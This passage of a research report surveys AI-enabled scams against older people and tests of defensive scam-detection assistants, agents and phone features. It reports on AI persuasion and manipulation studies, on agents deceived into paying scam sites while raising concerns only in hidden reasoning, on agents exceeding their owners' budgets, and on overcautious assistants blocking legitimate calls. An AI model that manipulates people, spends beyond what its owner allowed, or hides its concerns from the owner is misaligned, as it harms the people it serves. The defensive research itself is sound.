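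Hearing loss doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the older group did worse even when Herrmann and Cui removed the high frequencies that people tend to lose with age. Listeners who were better at recognising emotions from tone of voice were also better at spotting the computer-generated voice. But WaveNet's voices are not clones of anyone, and newer clones may lack the tone that gives a stock voice away.

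The largest study comes from an online game in which players hear a clip and guess whether it is real. In the 2021 version, with 472 players, older people did worse. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated the game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems and found no meaningful trend with age. However, the players chose to take part and were mostly young, and the published results by age cover only ages 18 to 49.

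Müller and Choong also found that players had become more suspicious of genuine recordings. Players correctly identified only 64 per cent of the real clips, down from 73 per cent in 2021, while the share of fakes they identified was almost unchanged at 71 per cent. Suspicion can also do harm, for example if a parent hangs up on a child who really has been in an accident. An assistant that can confirm a genuine call would help with this as well as with fraud.

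All these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas Sharon Brightwell thought she was hearing her daughter. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a speaker well may be harder to fool. But nobody had told Brightwell to listen for a fake, and the voice she heard was sobbing.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Some frauds, and most manipulation, depend on a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade 6,923 participants by text. On political issues, AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, a task closer to a scammer's aim than changing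 political opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than human persuaders on political issues, with a statistically clear lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. Only two of 14 traits changed the size of the lead. It was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for those who knew more). Some groups could still be much easier to persuade than others, even where AI's lead is the same. For example, if human persuaders shifted an older group by 15 points and a younger group by 5, and AI shifted them by 20 and 10, AI's lead would be 5 points in both groups.

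Most of AI's lead over the debaters came from how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been practising against it. An AI caller has to speak at roughly human speed, so AI may have less of an advantage over human scammers on the phone.

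The effect of AI persuasion also depends on how often persuasive conversations happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the topic.

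Most differences between subgroups in that experiment were too small to separate from chance. People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), but this difference could also be due to chance. The result is reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about fraud, because a scammer can start the conversation instead of waiting for an opening.

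*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups in Japan, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each person answered two moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five others, and was then shown ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite answer.

| Dilemma | Younger people who reversed their answer | Older people who reversed their answer |
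|---|---|---|
| Diverting a trolley towards one person | 23% | 39% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in reversals could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although older people's ratings shifted significantly further in the first dilemma. Novelty may also explain the difference, since only 12 per cent of the older group had used a chatbot before, compared with 84 per cent of the students. The experiment did not compare the chatbot's arguments with a person's, and changing one's mind about a trolley problem after hearing a good argument is weak evidence of gullibility.

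Other experiments cover more places but provide less information about age. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model's effects differed between countries and between financial, health and policy questions, so a result from Britain may not hold in India. Small studies often include no older people. The 120 participants in *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) were between 19 and 54, with an average age of 29, and all had used conversational AI before.

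### Cognitive decline and loneliness

Age is partly a stand-in for other factors, such as memory, which is still excellent in many 80-year-olds. In the phishing study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older people with poorer working memory did worse on both tests if they carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This combined effect of age and working memory did not appear in people without the variant.

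The finding may not hold up, because only 46 participants carried the variant and working memory was the only one of seven mental abilities to show the effect. Seven independent tests have roughly a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result by accident. Both phishing tests gave the same result, which makes an accident less likely, though the same people took both.

Poor judgement about scams may appear before any diagnosis of cognitive impairment. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* describes a study that followed older people without dementia for six years. Those with low scam awareness at the start were more likely to develop mild cognitive impairment, even after allowing for their overall mental ability. If poor judgement does appear first, a programme that gives free assistants only to people diagnosed with dementia would miss some who already need one.

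Tamura and colleagues found that lower cognitive scores were associated with reversals among older people in the footbridge dilemma but not in the other dilemma. Their participants had no history of dementia, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants all had normal cognitive functioning. These experiments therefore probably understate the danger to people with serious cognitive impairment, who also have the most trouble using an assistant.

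There is less evidence on loneliness, and it comes mainly from experts and victims. Think Global Health, an online magazine, reports that a third of older American adults are lonely and a quarter are socially isolated, and quotes researchers who see this as an opportunity for criminals. One romance scam victim already knew that the "woman" texting every morning was a bot that felt no love, so a warning that the sender was fake would have given the victim no new information. The victim valued the messages because the victim's children did not call even once a month.

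AI may be good at providing such company. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated romance scam with 22 participants, in which 46 per cent complied with a request from an AI partner and 18 per cent with one from a human partner. Participants also trusted the AI more. The study measured how much they generally trusted other people, not how lonely they were. To find out whether loneliness itself raises the risk, researchers could measure it before running the same simulation, then check whether lonely people comply more often than others of the same age and health.

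### Why test results and losses can disagree

Older people can be easier to deceive and still lose money less often. Suppose a 75-year-old faces 50 serious scam attempts a year and falls for 2 in every 1,000, while a 30-year-old who shops and socialises online faces 150 and falls for 1 in every 1,000. The older person has a 10 per cent chance of being defrauded that year and the younger person about 15 per cent. If a fraud costs the older person $20,000 and the younger person $2,000, their expected losses are about $2,000 and $300. These invented figures fit both the field experiments and the victim records.

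Volunteers also differ from the population. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants had nearly 16 years of education on average, and Herrmann and Cui recruited online and excluded people who used hearing aids. Older people who sign up for online experiments are probably better with computers than most people their age, so the real gap between older and younger people would be larger than the measured one.

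Low stakes could push the results either way. People judging clips for a few dollars may not try very hard, but they also have no frightening caller telling them to hurry. A click is also only the first step towards losing money. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites a study in which younger people were more susceptible when receiving and opening emails, while older people were more likely to fall for later steps, such as visiting the fake site. Which age group looked more vulnerable would therefore depend on which step a study counted.

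### Does AI make everyone equally easy to fool?

If fakes become good enough, being alert may stop helping. Suppose an alert person falls for 2 in 100 scam calls and a trusting person for 10. If voices then improve until both fall for 12, the alert person has lost their advantage. An assistant that blocks nine in ten of those calls would bring either of them down to about 1 in 100. The gap between people with and without an assistant could therefore grow while the gap between old and young shrinks.

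Some of the voice research is consistent with this. Age mattered for WaveNet's stock voices and in the 2021 game, but not for Barrington and colleagues' clones or in the 2026 game. Computer skills also help little. In the 2026 game, only self-described experts did better than the rest, by about four percentage points.

But the newer studies had too few older listeners to show that the age gap has closed. Players in 2026 did not miss many more fakes overall than players in 2021, which suggests that the fakes do not yet fool everyone. They did worse on voices from commercial services, catching 61 per cent of them, which is still better than guessing. The text-message research suggests that people who are equally good at spotting a fake can still differ in whether they respond to it. For example, somebody who always rings back on a known number is fairly safe even from a perfect voice clone.

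A proper test would randomly send younger and older people crude or polished versions of the same scam, in their own inboxes or on their own phones. If AI reduces the differences in who is deceived, the age gap should be smaller for the polished version. The test would also need to record what people did after the first click, and include people with memory problems, with suitable safeguards. If about 30 per cent of people respond and each gets one message, reliably detecting a 10-point change in the age gap would take about 650 people in each of the four groups, or 2,600 in all, compared with 158 in the 2019 phishing trial.

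Müller and Choong's game already includes voices from both crude and convincing systems, so it could provide part of the answer if enough people over 65 played it. But outside researchers could not check the result, because the public data leaves out the players' ages.

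## Tests of defensive assistants: whether they help, and what a weaker one costs

Detection tests of an assistant measure whether the model recognises a scam, and outcome tests measure whether a person who has the model avoids the loss. Most of the evidence is about detection, where the best models now do very well and some small or old ones are useless. There is little evidence on outcomes, partly because researchers cannot expose volunteers to real theft. Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other show what happens when one side has a better model than the other, which neither detection nor outcome tests show.

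### How well models recognise scams

Published accuracy scores range from about 65 to 98 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the tests. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on labelling 2,742 real messages and posts as scam, clean or uncertain. The best two scored about 65 per cent. All nine models are now old, but the test was also hard, because the right answer for 802 of the samples was "uncertain". Even experts could not judge those samples without further information, such as the sender's address. An assistant would therefore need more than the text to judge nearly three in ten of the samples.

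Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, report 97.8 per cent accuracy on a set of whole conversations covering eight types of scam. Their system checks whether a phone number, email address or link belongs to the company the sender claims to represent. It also keeps a running summary of each conversation, which it reviews every five messages if nothing looks wrong and every two if the threat looks high.

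The summary matters for slow frauds in which no single message is suspicious. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* found that standard moderation tools missed romance scams of this kind, and the few flags they raised were false alarms. But the main model in Adnan and colleagues' system has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a phone, so anyone who wanted protection of this quality would have to send private conversations to a server.

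*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of strong and weak assistants. The researchers wrote 300 conversations between a prospective renter and someone offering a home, 240 of them scams, and showed them to five models a few messages at a time. After each instalment, the model had to either let the renter continue, tell them to verify something, warn them or tell them to stop. The table counts every response except "continue" as a warning.

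| Model | Scams that drew a warning | Harmless conversations that drew a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% |

The Llama model warned about a larger share of harmless conversations than of scams, so the renter could not use its warnings to identify scams. It also missed about 20 times as many scams as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The Qwen and Llama models are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so a privacy-minded owner might choose models like them. Both date from 2024, so the table mixes the effects of size and age, and a small model released today would probably do better.

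The Llama model warned about 32.5 per cent of scams that used obvious pressure, but only 17.5 per cent of the same scams in neutral language. AI makes it easy for scammers to remove such clues, so people with weak assistants may lose protection as scams become better written.

Even the best model often gave the wrong reason for its warning. In 60 of the scams, the person offering the property might be real but had no control over it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned about 51 of these but identified the problem at its first warning in only 16. A warning that gives the wrong reason can fail to protect the renter. If the assistant says to check the letting agent's identity, and the agent is a real person, the renter may still pay a deposit for a home the agent has no right to let.

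There is little evidence on how much worse assistants protect people in less common languages. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial filter for harmful text, which is not a scam detector. The filter wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless Ukrainian texts and 1.3 per cent of harmless English ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) simulated 18,648 scam conversations between AI models and found that the models behaved differently in Chinese and English. Neither paper measured how many more scams an assistant misses in a less common language.

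### When most warnings are wrong

An error rate that sounds low can still produce mostly false alarms, because most calls and messages are harmless. Suppose a household gets 1,000 a month, ten of which are scams. Its assistant catches 90 per cent of the scams and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everything else. The household gets nine correct warnings and about 30 false ones, so fewer than one warning in four is correct.

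If s is the share of messages that are scams, d the share of scams the assistant catches and f the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, the share of its warnings that are right is

s·d / (s·d + (1 − s)·f)

For half of this household's warnings to be right, f would have to fall from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If only one message in 1,000 were a scam, f would have to fall to 0.09 per cent.

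Many models do far worse. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Google's Gemini wrongly flagged 351 of 1,426 harmless messages, while another commercial model flagged 38. At Gemini's rate, the household above would get more than 240 false warnings a month. Training a model specially for fraud doesn't guarantee a low rate either. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 60.2 per cent for one such model. Adnan and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of harmless conversations, but they had chosen conversations that resembled scams, so its rate on ordinary chat should be lower.

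A perfect score on a small test can also be misleading. For each of three kinds of harm, the filter in *SITO* flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English texts. A filter that flags 3.2 per cent of harmless texts would still make no errors on such a test about one time in 40. *SITO*'s results therefore cannot rule out that rate, and at that rate only one flag in five would be correct.

False alarms can make people miss calls they need. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 older people, some of whom had missed important calls, such as medical notices, because they ignored unknown callers to protect themselves. An overcautious assistant would ignore such calls automatically. It would probably do the most harm to people whose genuine calls look suspicious, such as someone waiting to hear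 from a hospital or a benefits office.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose the household's assistant silently checks each of its 39 suspicions against an outside fact, such as the bank's published phone number. If this clears nine in ten of the false alarms and wrongly clears one of the nine scams, the household gets eight correct warnings and three false ones. The ability to look things up may therefore help the owner more than a model that is slightly better at reading messages.

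### Whether people act on the warnings

A correct warning helps only if the user heeds it. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) tested a model that predicts what a scammer would say next. If the sender then says much the same, the user has a reason to be suspicious. The model's predictions were close in 14 of 16 scam conversations.

In a trial with 78 people, help from an assistant made participants better at recognising scams. But those who were already good at it valued the help most, while those under 25 did worse on job scams and found the help less useful. If the people most at risk are the least interested in an assistant's advice, giving everyone the same assistant could widen the gap in protection.

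Trusting an assistant too much is also a risk. In two studies with 100 and 45 participants, Adnan and colleagues found that people reported more trust in AI scam detection, and more confidence in themselves, after trying the system. The studies had no control group, and greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. An owner who assumes they are safe whenever the assistant gives no warning will be less careful with whatever it misses.

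Suppose an assistant misses a share m of scams, and its owner heeds every warning but becomes k times as likely to fall for a scam it doesn't flag. The owner's risk is then m × k times what it would be without the assistant, so the assistant leaves the owner worse off once k exceeds 1/m. An assistant that misses 4 per cent of scams, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the rental test, helps until its owner becomes 25 times as likely to fall for an unflagged scam. One that misses 76 per cent, like the Llama model, does harm if its owner becomes just a third more likely to fall for one.

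These trials provide little evidence about older people. Almost nobody in Adnan and colleagues' studies was over 65. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) usefully compared no alert, a single alert and continuous alerts during a simulated phone scam, but all 98 participants were aged 20 to 59. None of the trials included people with memory problems.

An experiment on bargaining suggests that the timing of an AI's advice matters. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with optional help from an AI model. In one version the AI acted as a coach, commenting only after the player had drafted a move. Players who asked for its view on whether to accept an offer kept their original decision 96 per cent of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite. Only 30.5 per cent changed an offer of their own after hearing its comments.

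Players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, which probably made them more stubborn. But a scam victim is also in a hurry. Sharon Brightwell had made up her mind by the time she was on her way to the bank, and an assistant that spoke up then would have been in the same position as the coach.

### When the assistant does the paying

An assistant that acts for its owner avoids ignored warnings, but scammers can deceive the assistant instead. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages and sent agents to them with ordinary requests, such as booking a rental or withdrawing a bonus. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final harmful step, usually a payment. Across six recent models, the deception rate ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

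The same models identified 97 per cent of the scam sites when Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether each site was legitimate, including 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them. Phishing experiments found a similar gap between people's ability to spot phishing and their actual behaviour. A detection score can greatly overstate how safe an agent is while it is doing a task.

In 45 per cent of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had already mentioned a specific risk on the site. Agents that raised a concern and went ahead usually cited the user's request as their reason. One was asked to withdraw a bonus of 100 roubles, found that the site required a 200-rouble fee first, and paid it. It had treated the request as permission to accept whatever terms the site attached. An owner might not find out in time, because the concern often appeared only in the model's internal reasoning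 and not in its messages.

Agents went ahead with 28 per cent of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One likely reason is that agents can easily follow a rule against giving passwords to strange sites, but a shopping agent has to pay strangers to be useful.

Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. A company could build the warning about scams into every version of its assistant, including the free one, so some of the difference in quality between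 assistants has little to do with price.

The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the agents were easier to deceive than their owners would have been. Wu and colleagues also made every site show a clear sign of fraud before the final step, which real scammers have no reason to do. The sites didn't change during the experiment, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a site until it deceived agents, or use prompt injection.

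### What a weaker agent costs in a negotiation

Bargaining experiments do include an opponent that responds. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents haggled over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its owner's budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, buyers with a weaker model paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1, or $220 to $420 more on a $20,000 car.

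Sellers with weaker models earned even less, about 7 to 14 per cent below the baseline. These percentages come from 39 deals that every pairing completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the percentages.

In the transcripts, some weak buyers lost money by revealing their budget when the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Other agents agreed to spend more than their owner's limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and only when the budget was below the retail price. People with little money would therefore be most at risk of an agent spending money they don't have.

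Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a more formal problem, in which a buyer and a supplier agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how much demand to expect. They mainly measured the buyer's share of the surplus, which is both sides' total gain from the deal. The table shows that share for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini.

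| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Against the stronger seller, a buyer using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 gained 2.7 fewer points, a reduction of about 7 per cent. The stronger model did better mainly by holding out. As a seller, it took 2.46 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 2.03 for the weaker model.

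In the table, if both sides start with GPT-5-mini and the seller upgrades, the buyer loses 6.7 points. If the buyer then upgrades too, they recover only 2.7 of those points. A consumer who buys a better agent because companies have better ones could therefore still end up worse off than before anyone upgraded.

Factors other than general ability also mattered. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to strong models from other companies. The agents' instructions about patience affected how they divided the surplus much more than the choice between stronger and weaker models did. Agents that treated delay as costly conceded more.

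This could help people who need money quickly, since they can tell an agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. But Liang and Xu told each agent how patient the other was. A real opponent would have no reason to believe the agent was patient, and might know that the seller has rent due soon.

The experiment closest to ordinary life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, without human involvement once trading began. It ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

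For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The difference could begin with the asking price. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and let several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35.

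People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the deals almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. They gave these ratings after seeing their results from all four markets, far more than a real customer would see.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the four sets of results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the ranking is not enough to show whether they could tell the difference.

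Trading ping-pong balls with colleagues is also a less demanding test than dealing with a company as a customer. But if people can't tell that their agent is worse, they have no reason to switch to a better one. Fraud is easier to notice, at least once the money is gone, though victims may blame the scammer or themselves rather than the assistant for not warning them.

### Who lets an agent negotiate for them

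In the chip-trading game, Zhu, Thain and colleagues offered each player three kinds of help from the same AI model: the coach, an adviser that suggested moves, and a delegate that made moves without asking. Afterwards, 44 per cent of players said they would choose the adviser in future, 19 per cent the delegate, and 21 per cent no AI at all.

Yet only the delegate seemed to help. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain, and access to the delegate raised this by about 8 points. The adviser and the coach made no clear difference, partly because players ignored their suggestions or chose more cautious versions of them. The delegate's advantage could be luck, because it was no longer statistically significant after Zhu, Thain and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment.

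Between 28 and 38 per cent of players, depending on the kind of AI help, never used it to make an offer. People who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. Those who wanted no AI had been, on average, the least confident about the game, though the margins of error are wide. If the same holds for fraud, some of the people who feel least able to protect themselves will turn down an assistant.

Delegates may also have helped players who didn't use them. In games with a delegate, players who made all their own offers gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier games without AI. This too may be chance, or the players who chose to go without help may have been better at the game. The comparison with fraud is also loose, because a good trade benefits both sides, so one player's clever agent can make another player richer, while a scam's victim gains nothing.

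### Is a basic assistant good enough?

Liang and Xu's results suggest that how much a weaker agent disadvantages its user depends on whether the harm comes from a blunder or from a stronger opponent. When OpenAI's models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's share barely changed as the models improved. It was 40 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 42 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 38 per cent for GPT-5.2. But the share of deals that lost money for one side fell from 36 per cent with GPT-4o-mini to zero with GPT-5.2. Most of these losses were miscalculations, such as a buyer paying more than the goods would bring in. Once an agent is good enough to avoid blunders, further improvement gives little more protection against them, but its share of the surplus still depends on how good the other side's agent is.

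A fake family emergency looks like the first case. If the assistant can check the story, a more convincing voice does little to help the scammer. The same goes for a known fake shop or a caller who claims to be from the bank. Against these threats, a basic assistant with access to the right facts could protect its owner about as well as an expensive one, as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

Haggling and high-pressure selling look like the second case. The seller is often a company that can afford the best model, while the customer may have a small one that runs on a phone. Giving everyone a basic assistant would prevent the worst deals but leave most of that imbalance.

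Long investment and romance frauds, which take most of the money, are harder to classify. Some contain a fact that a basic assistant could check, such as whether a trading platform has a licence. But the scammer may have months to win the victim's trust and explain away each warning, so the outcome may depend on whether the scammer or the assistant is more persuasive. None of these experiments tested a scammer and an assistant competing to persuade a real person over months.

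Attacks on the assistant itself are a contest too. Attackers who tune their messages to get past an assistant will probably start with the free version, because it is likely to have the most users. The rental conversations and scam websites in the tests were not tuned this way, so a basic assistant that does well on them could do much worse after a year of wide use. Flaws in a phone's software fit neither case, because the manufacturer has to repair them.

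Fraud also differs from bargaining because refusing is nearly always safe. A weak assistant can let through as few scams as a strong one if it blocks more of everything, but its owner then misses more legitimate calls and has more legitimate purchases cancelled. Two neighbours could lose equally little to fraud while only one of them keeps missing calls from the hospital. Measuring the protection gap only by money stolen would miss this difference.

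An assistant's access can also matter more than its ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that online platforms can block users' agents or make them work badly, often in secret. A less capable assistant that can put a payment on hold may therefore protect its owner better than a more capable one that cannot.

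## Deployed products: how protection reaches people through phones, networks and paid services

As of December 2026, some phones can analyse a call as it happens and warn their owner that it sounds like a scam. This protection mostly comes free with the phone, so income matters mainly because it limits which phone a person can afford. Access also depends on country, language and knowing which setting to change, because makers ship many of the most capable features switched off.

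| Protection | Who can have it | What the owner has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for known spam texts | People whose phone uses Google Messages | Nothing |
| Verified bank calls | Customers of participating banks with Android 11 or later | Install the bank's app and sign in |
| Google's Scam Detection for calls | Owners of eligible Pixels in 15 markets and some Samsung Galaxy phones in four countries | Switch it on |
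| Enhanced protection for texts | People who use Google Messages, though some parts need newer phones | Switch it on |
| iPhone call screening | Owners of an iPhone 11 or later, in certain languages and regions | Switch it on |
| Apple's Impersonation Risk Detection | iPhone owners with iOS 27, in apps that support it | Switch it on |
| OnGuardAI | People in the United States | Pay a subscription |

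### Android's warnings

Scam Detection for calls is the closest of these to the assistant that might have helped Sharon Brightwell. An AI model on the phone monitors the conversation and shows an alert if the caller's speech fits a common fraud pattern. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Majik B., an IT professional in California who took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address, and Majik stayed on the line longer than he normally would. When the alert appeared, he hung up, opened his bank's app and found no suspicious charge. He was already familiar with such scams, so knowledge alone had not been enough, though a success story chosen by the seller is weak evidence.

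The conversation never leaves the phone, which protects privacy but requires a phone powerful enough to run the model. Earlier in 2026 Google offered the feature on Pixels in 12 countries. By December it had added Singapore, Indonesia and Poland, and had extended the feature to some Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*). None of these markets is in Africa. Xiaomi and vivo models may get the feature next, based on signs found in Google's phone app (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*).

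Google ships Scam Detection for calls switched off by default so that users stay in control of it. That choice may limit coverage as much as the list of supported phones does. Suppose 30 people in every 100 own a supported phone and 5 of those 30 switch the feature on. Switching it on by default would raise coverage from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. Keeping it off by default but giving the other 70 people supported phones would raise coverage to only about 17 per cent, if they switched it on at the same rate. However, if the feature were on by default, phones would analyse the calls of people who never agreed to it, many of whom already worry about privacy.

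Text messaging is similarly split between a basic filter that everyone gets and a better one that users have to turn on. In October 2026 Google announced Enhanced protection for Google Messages, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, describes as an opt-in setting. It sends conversations with unknown senders to a larger AI model on a server, encrypted so that, according to Google, even its own staff cannot read them. In principle a server could analyze messages as well for a cheap phone as for an expensive one. But the feature that checks unfamiliar links before the user opens them runs on the phone itself and works only on supported phones. The setting had begun to reach users by 23 October, according to Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*.

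Language also limits who is protected. Scam Detection for texts works in more than 20 countries and in languages including Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish. But the more capable version, which Google says is better at catching slow romance and job scams, launched first on the newest expensive phones in the United States, Canada and Britain.

### Checks that need no clever model

Some of Android's other protections depend much less on the quality of the phone. The best example is verified financial calls, described in Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). When a call appears to come from the owner's bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If it isn't, the phone ends the call. Banks can also list numbers they never use for outgoing calls, and Android ends any call that appears to come from one.

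A basic assistant could do this kind of outside check as well as an expensive one. The check works on any phone with Android 11 or later, however convincing the caller's voice is. The first banks to take part were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, and Banco do Brasil has since worked with Google too. Someone who banks at a branch, or with a bank that has not joined, gets no benefit. The check also covers only calls that seem to come from the bank, so a scammer who rings from an ordinary number and claims to be the fraud department would probably get through.

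A related feature, fake call detection, looks for scammers impersonating someone in the owner's contacts. It runs on Android 12 and later and became available worldwide in December 2026. Sharma reports that it has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June. That figure does not show how many of the calls were fake or how many recipients would have paid a scammer.

Android also blocks certain actions during phone calls, in case a scammer is giving the owner instructions. According to Android Authority, Google first tried this in Singapore, then stopped users everywhere from disabling Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, during a call. In December 2026 it also blocked access to the phone's developer options during calls with unknown contacts. Android 15 and later versions blank out login and payment screens while the owner is sharing the screen. Google's *Android expands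 pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a trial aimed at callers who persuade people to share their screens.

Blocks like these could help people who ignore warnings, including those whom a caller has coached to ignore them. They rarely inconvenience the owner, because hardly anyone has a good reason to disable a malware scanner during a call from a stranger. Payments are harder to block. People often pay someone while talking to them, so a phone that refused every payment during a call would stop many legitimate ones.

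### Apple leaves the response to the app

In a talk for developers, an Apple engineer explained that an app cannot distinguish a payment the user wants to make from one that somebody has pressured them into. The iPhone has more information because it can detect what else has been happening on the device. Apple therefore estimates the risk and lets the app decide what to do.

*Apple's new iOS 27 feature looks for signs you're being scammed* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Impersonation Risk Detection works. An app can request a risk rating when the user makes a payment or changes a password. The phone calculates the rating from signs such as the number of recent calls and emails, the timing of the user's actions and basic sensor data, without reading messages or photos. The app receives only the rating, which is "high", "medium" or "unknown", and can then show a warning, impose a wait or ask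 the user to prove who they are.

The feature therefore protects only people who have switched it on and who use an app that makes the request. Apple has not named those apps, according to Zahn in *Apple iOS 27*. Two iPhone owners with identical settings can get different protection if one's bank delays a suspicious payment and the other's shows a message the customer can dismiss. A badly designed app could even do harm by displaying "unknown" as a green tick. "Unknown" means only that the phone found no sign of a scam, so the tick would reassure people whom a careful scammer had deceived.

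Turning the iPhone's scam-prevention feature on or off can take up to 24 hours. Digital Trends' *Your iPhone will soon warn you before you fall for a scam* explains that the delay prevents a scammer from talking the user into switching the feature off during a call. It can also delay protection for someone who switches the feature on. That makes the default setting more important, and Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here’s how to enable it*, confirms that the feature is off by default.

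The iPhone can also answer unknown callers and ask why they are calling. Gulf News' *Annoyed by junk calls to your iPhone?* notes that this works on the iPhone 11 and later, including fairly old phones, but again the owner has to find it in the settings, and some can't. In *Missing 'Call Screening' option in iPhone 16's Phone app* (2025), a user with a new phone asks where the option is, and another replies with Apple's list of supported languages and regions.

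Samsung relies partly on other companies. Its phone app uses technology from Hiya to identify callers and filter spam, and some Galaxy phones now also have Google's Scam Detection.

### What the tests of phones found

*Mobile Device Security Scorecard* (West and Hennessy, 2025) has the most useful independent results, although Google distributes the report. Testers from the security company Pen Test Partners sent phishing by text, email, messaging app and phone call to six leading phones. Some of the phishing was generic and contained links already known to be malicious. The rest used custom wording and new links.

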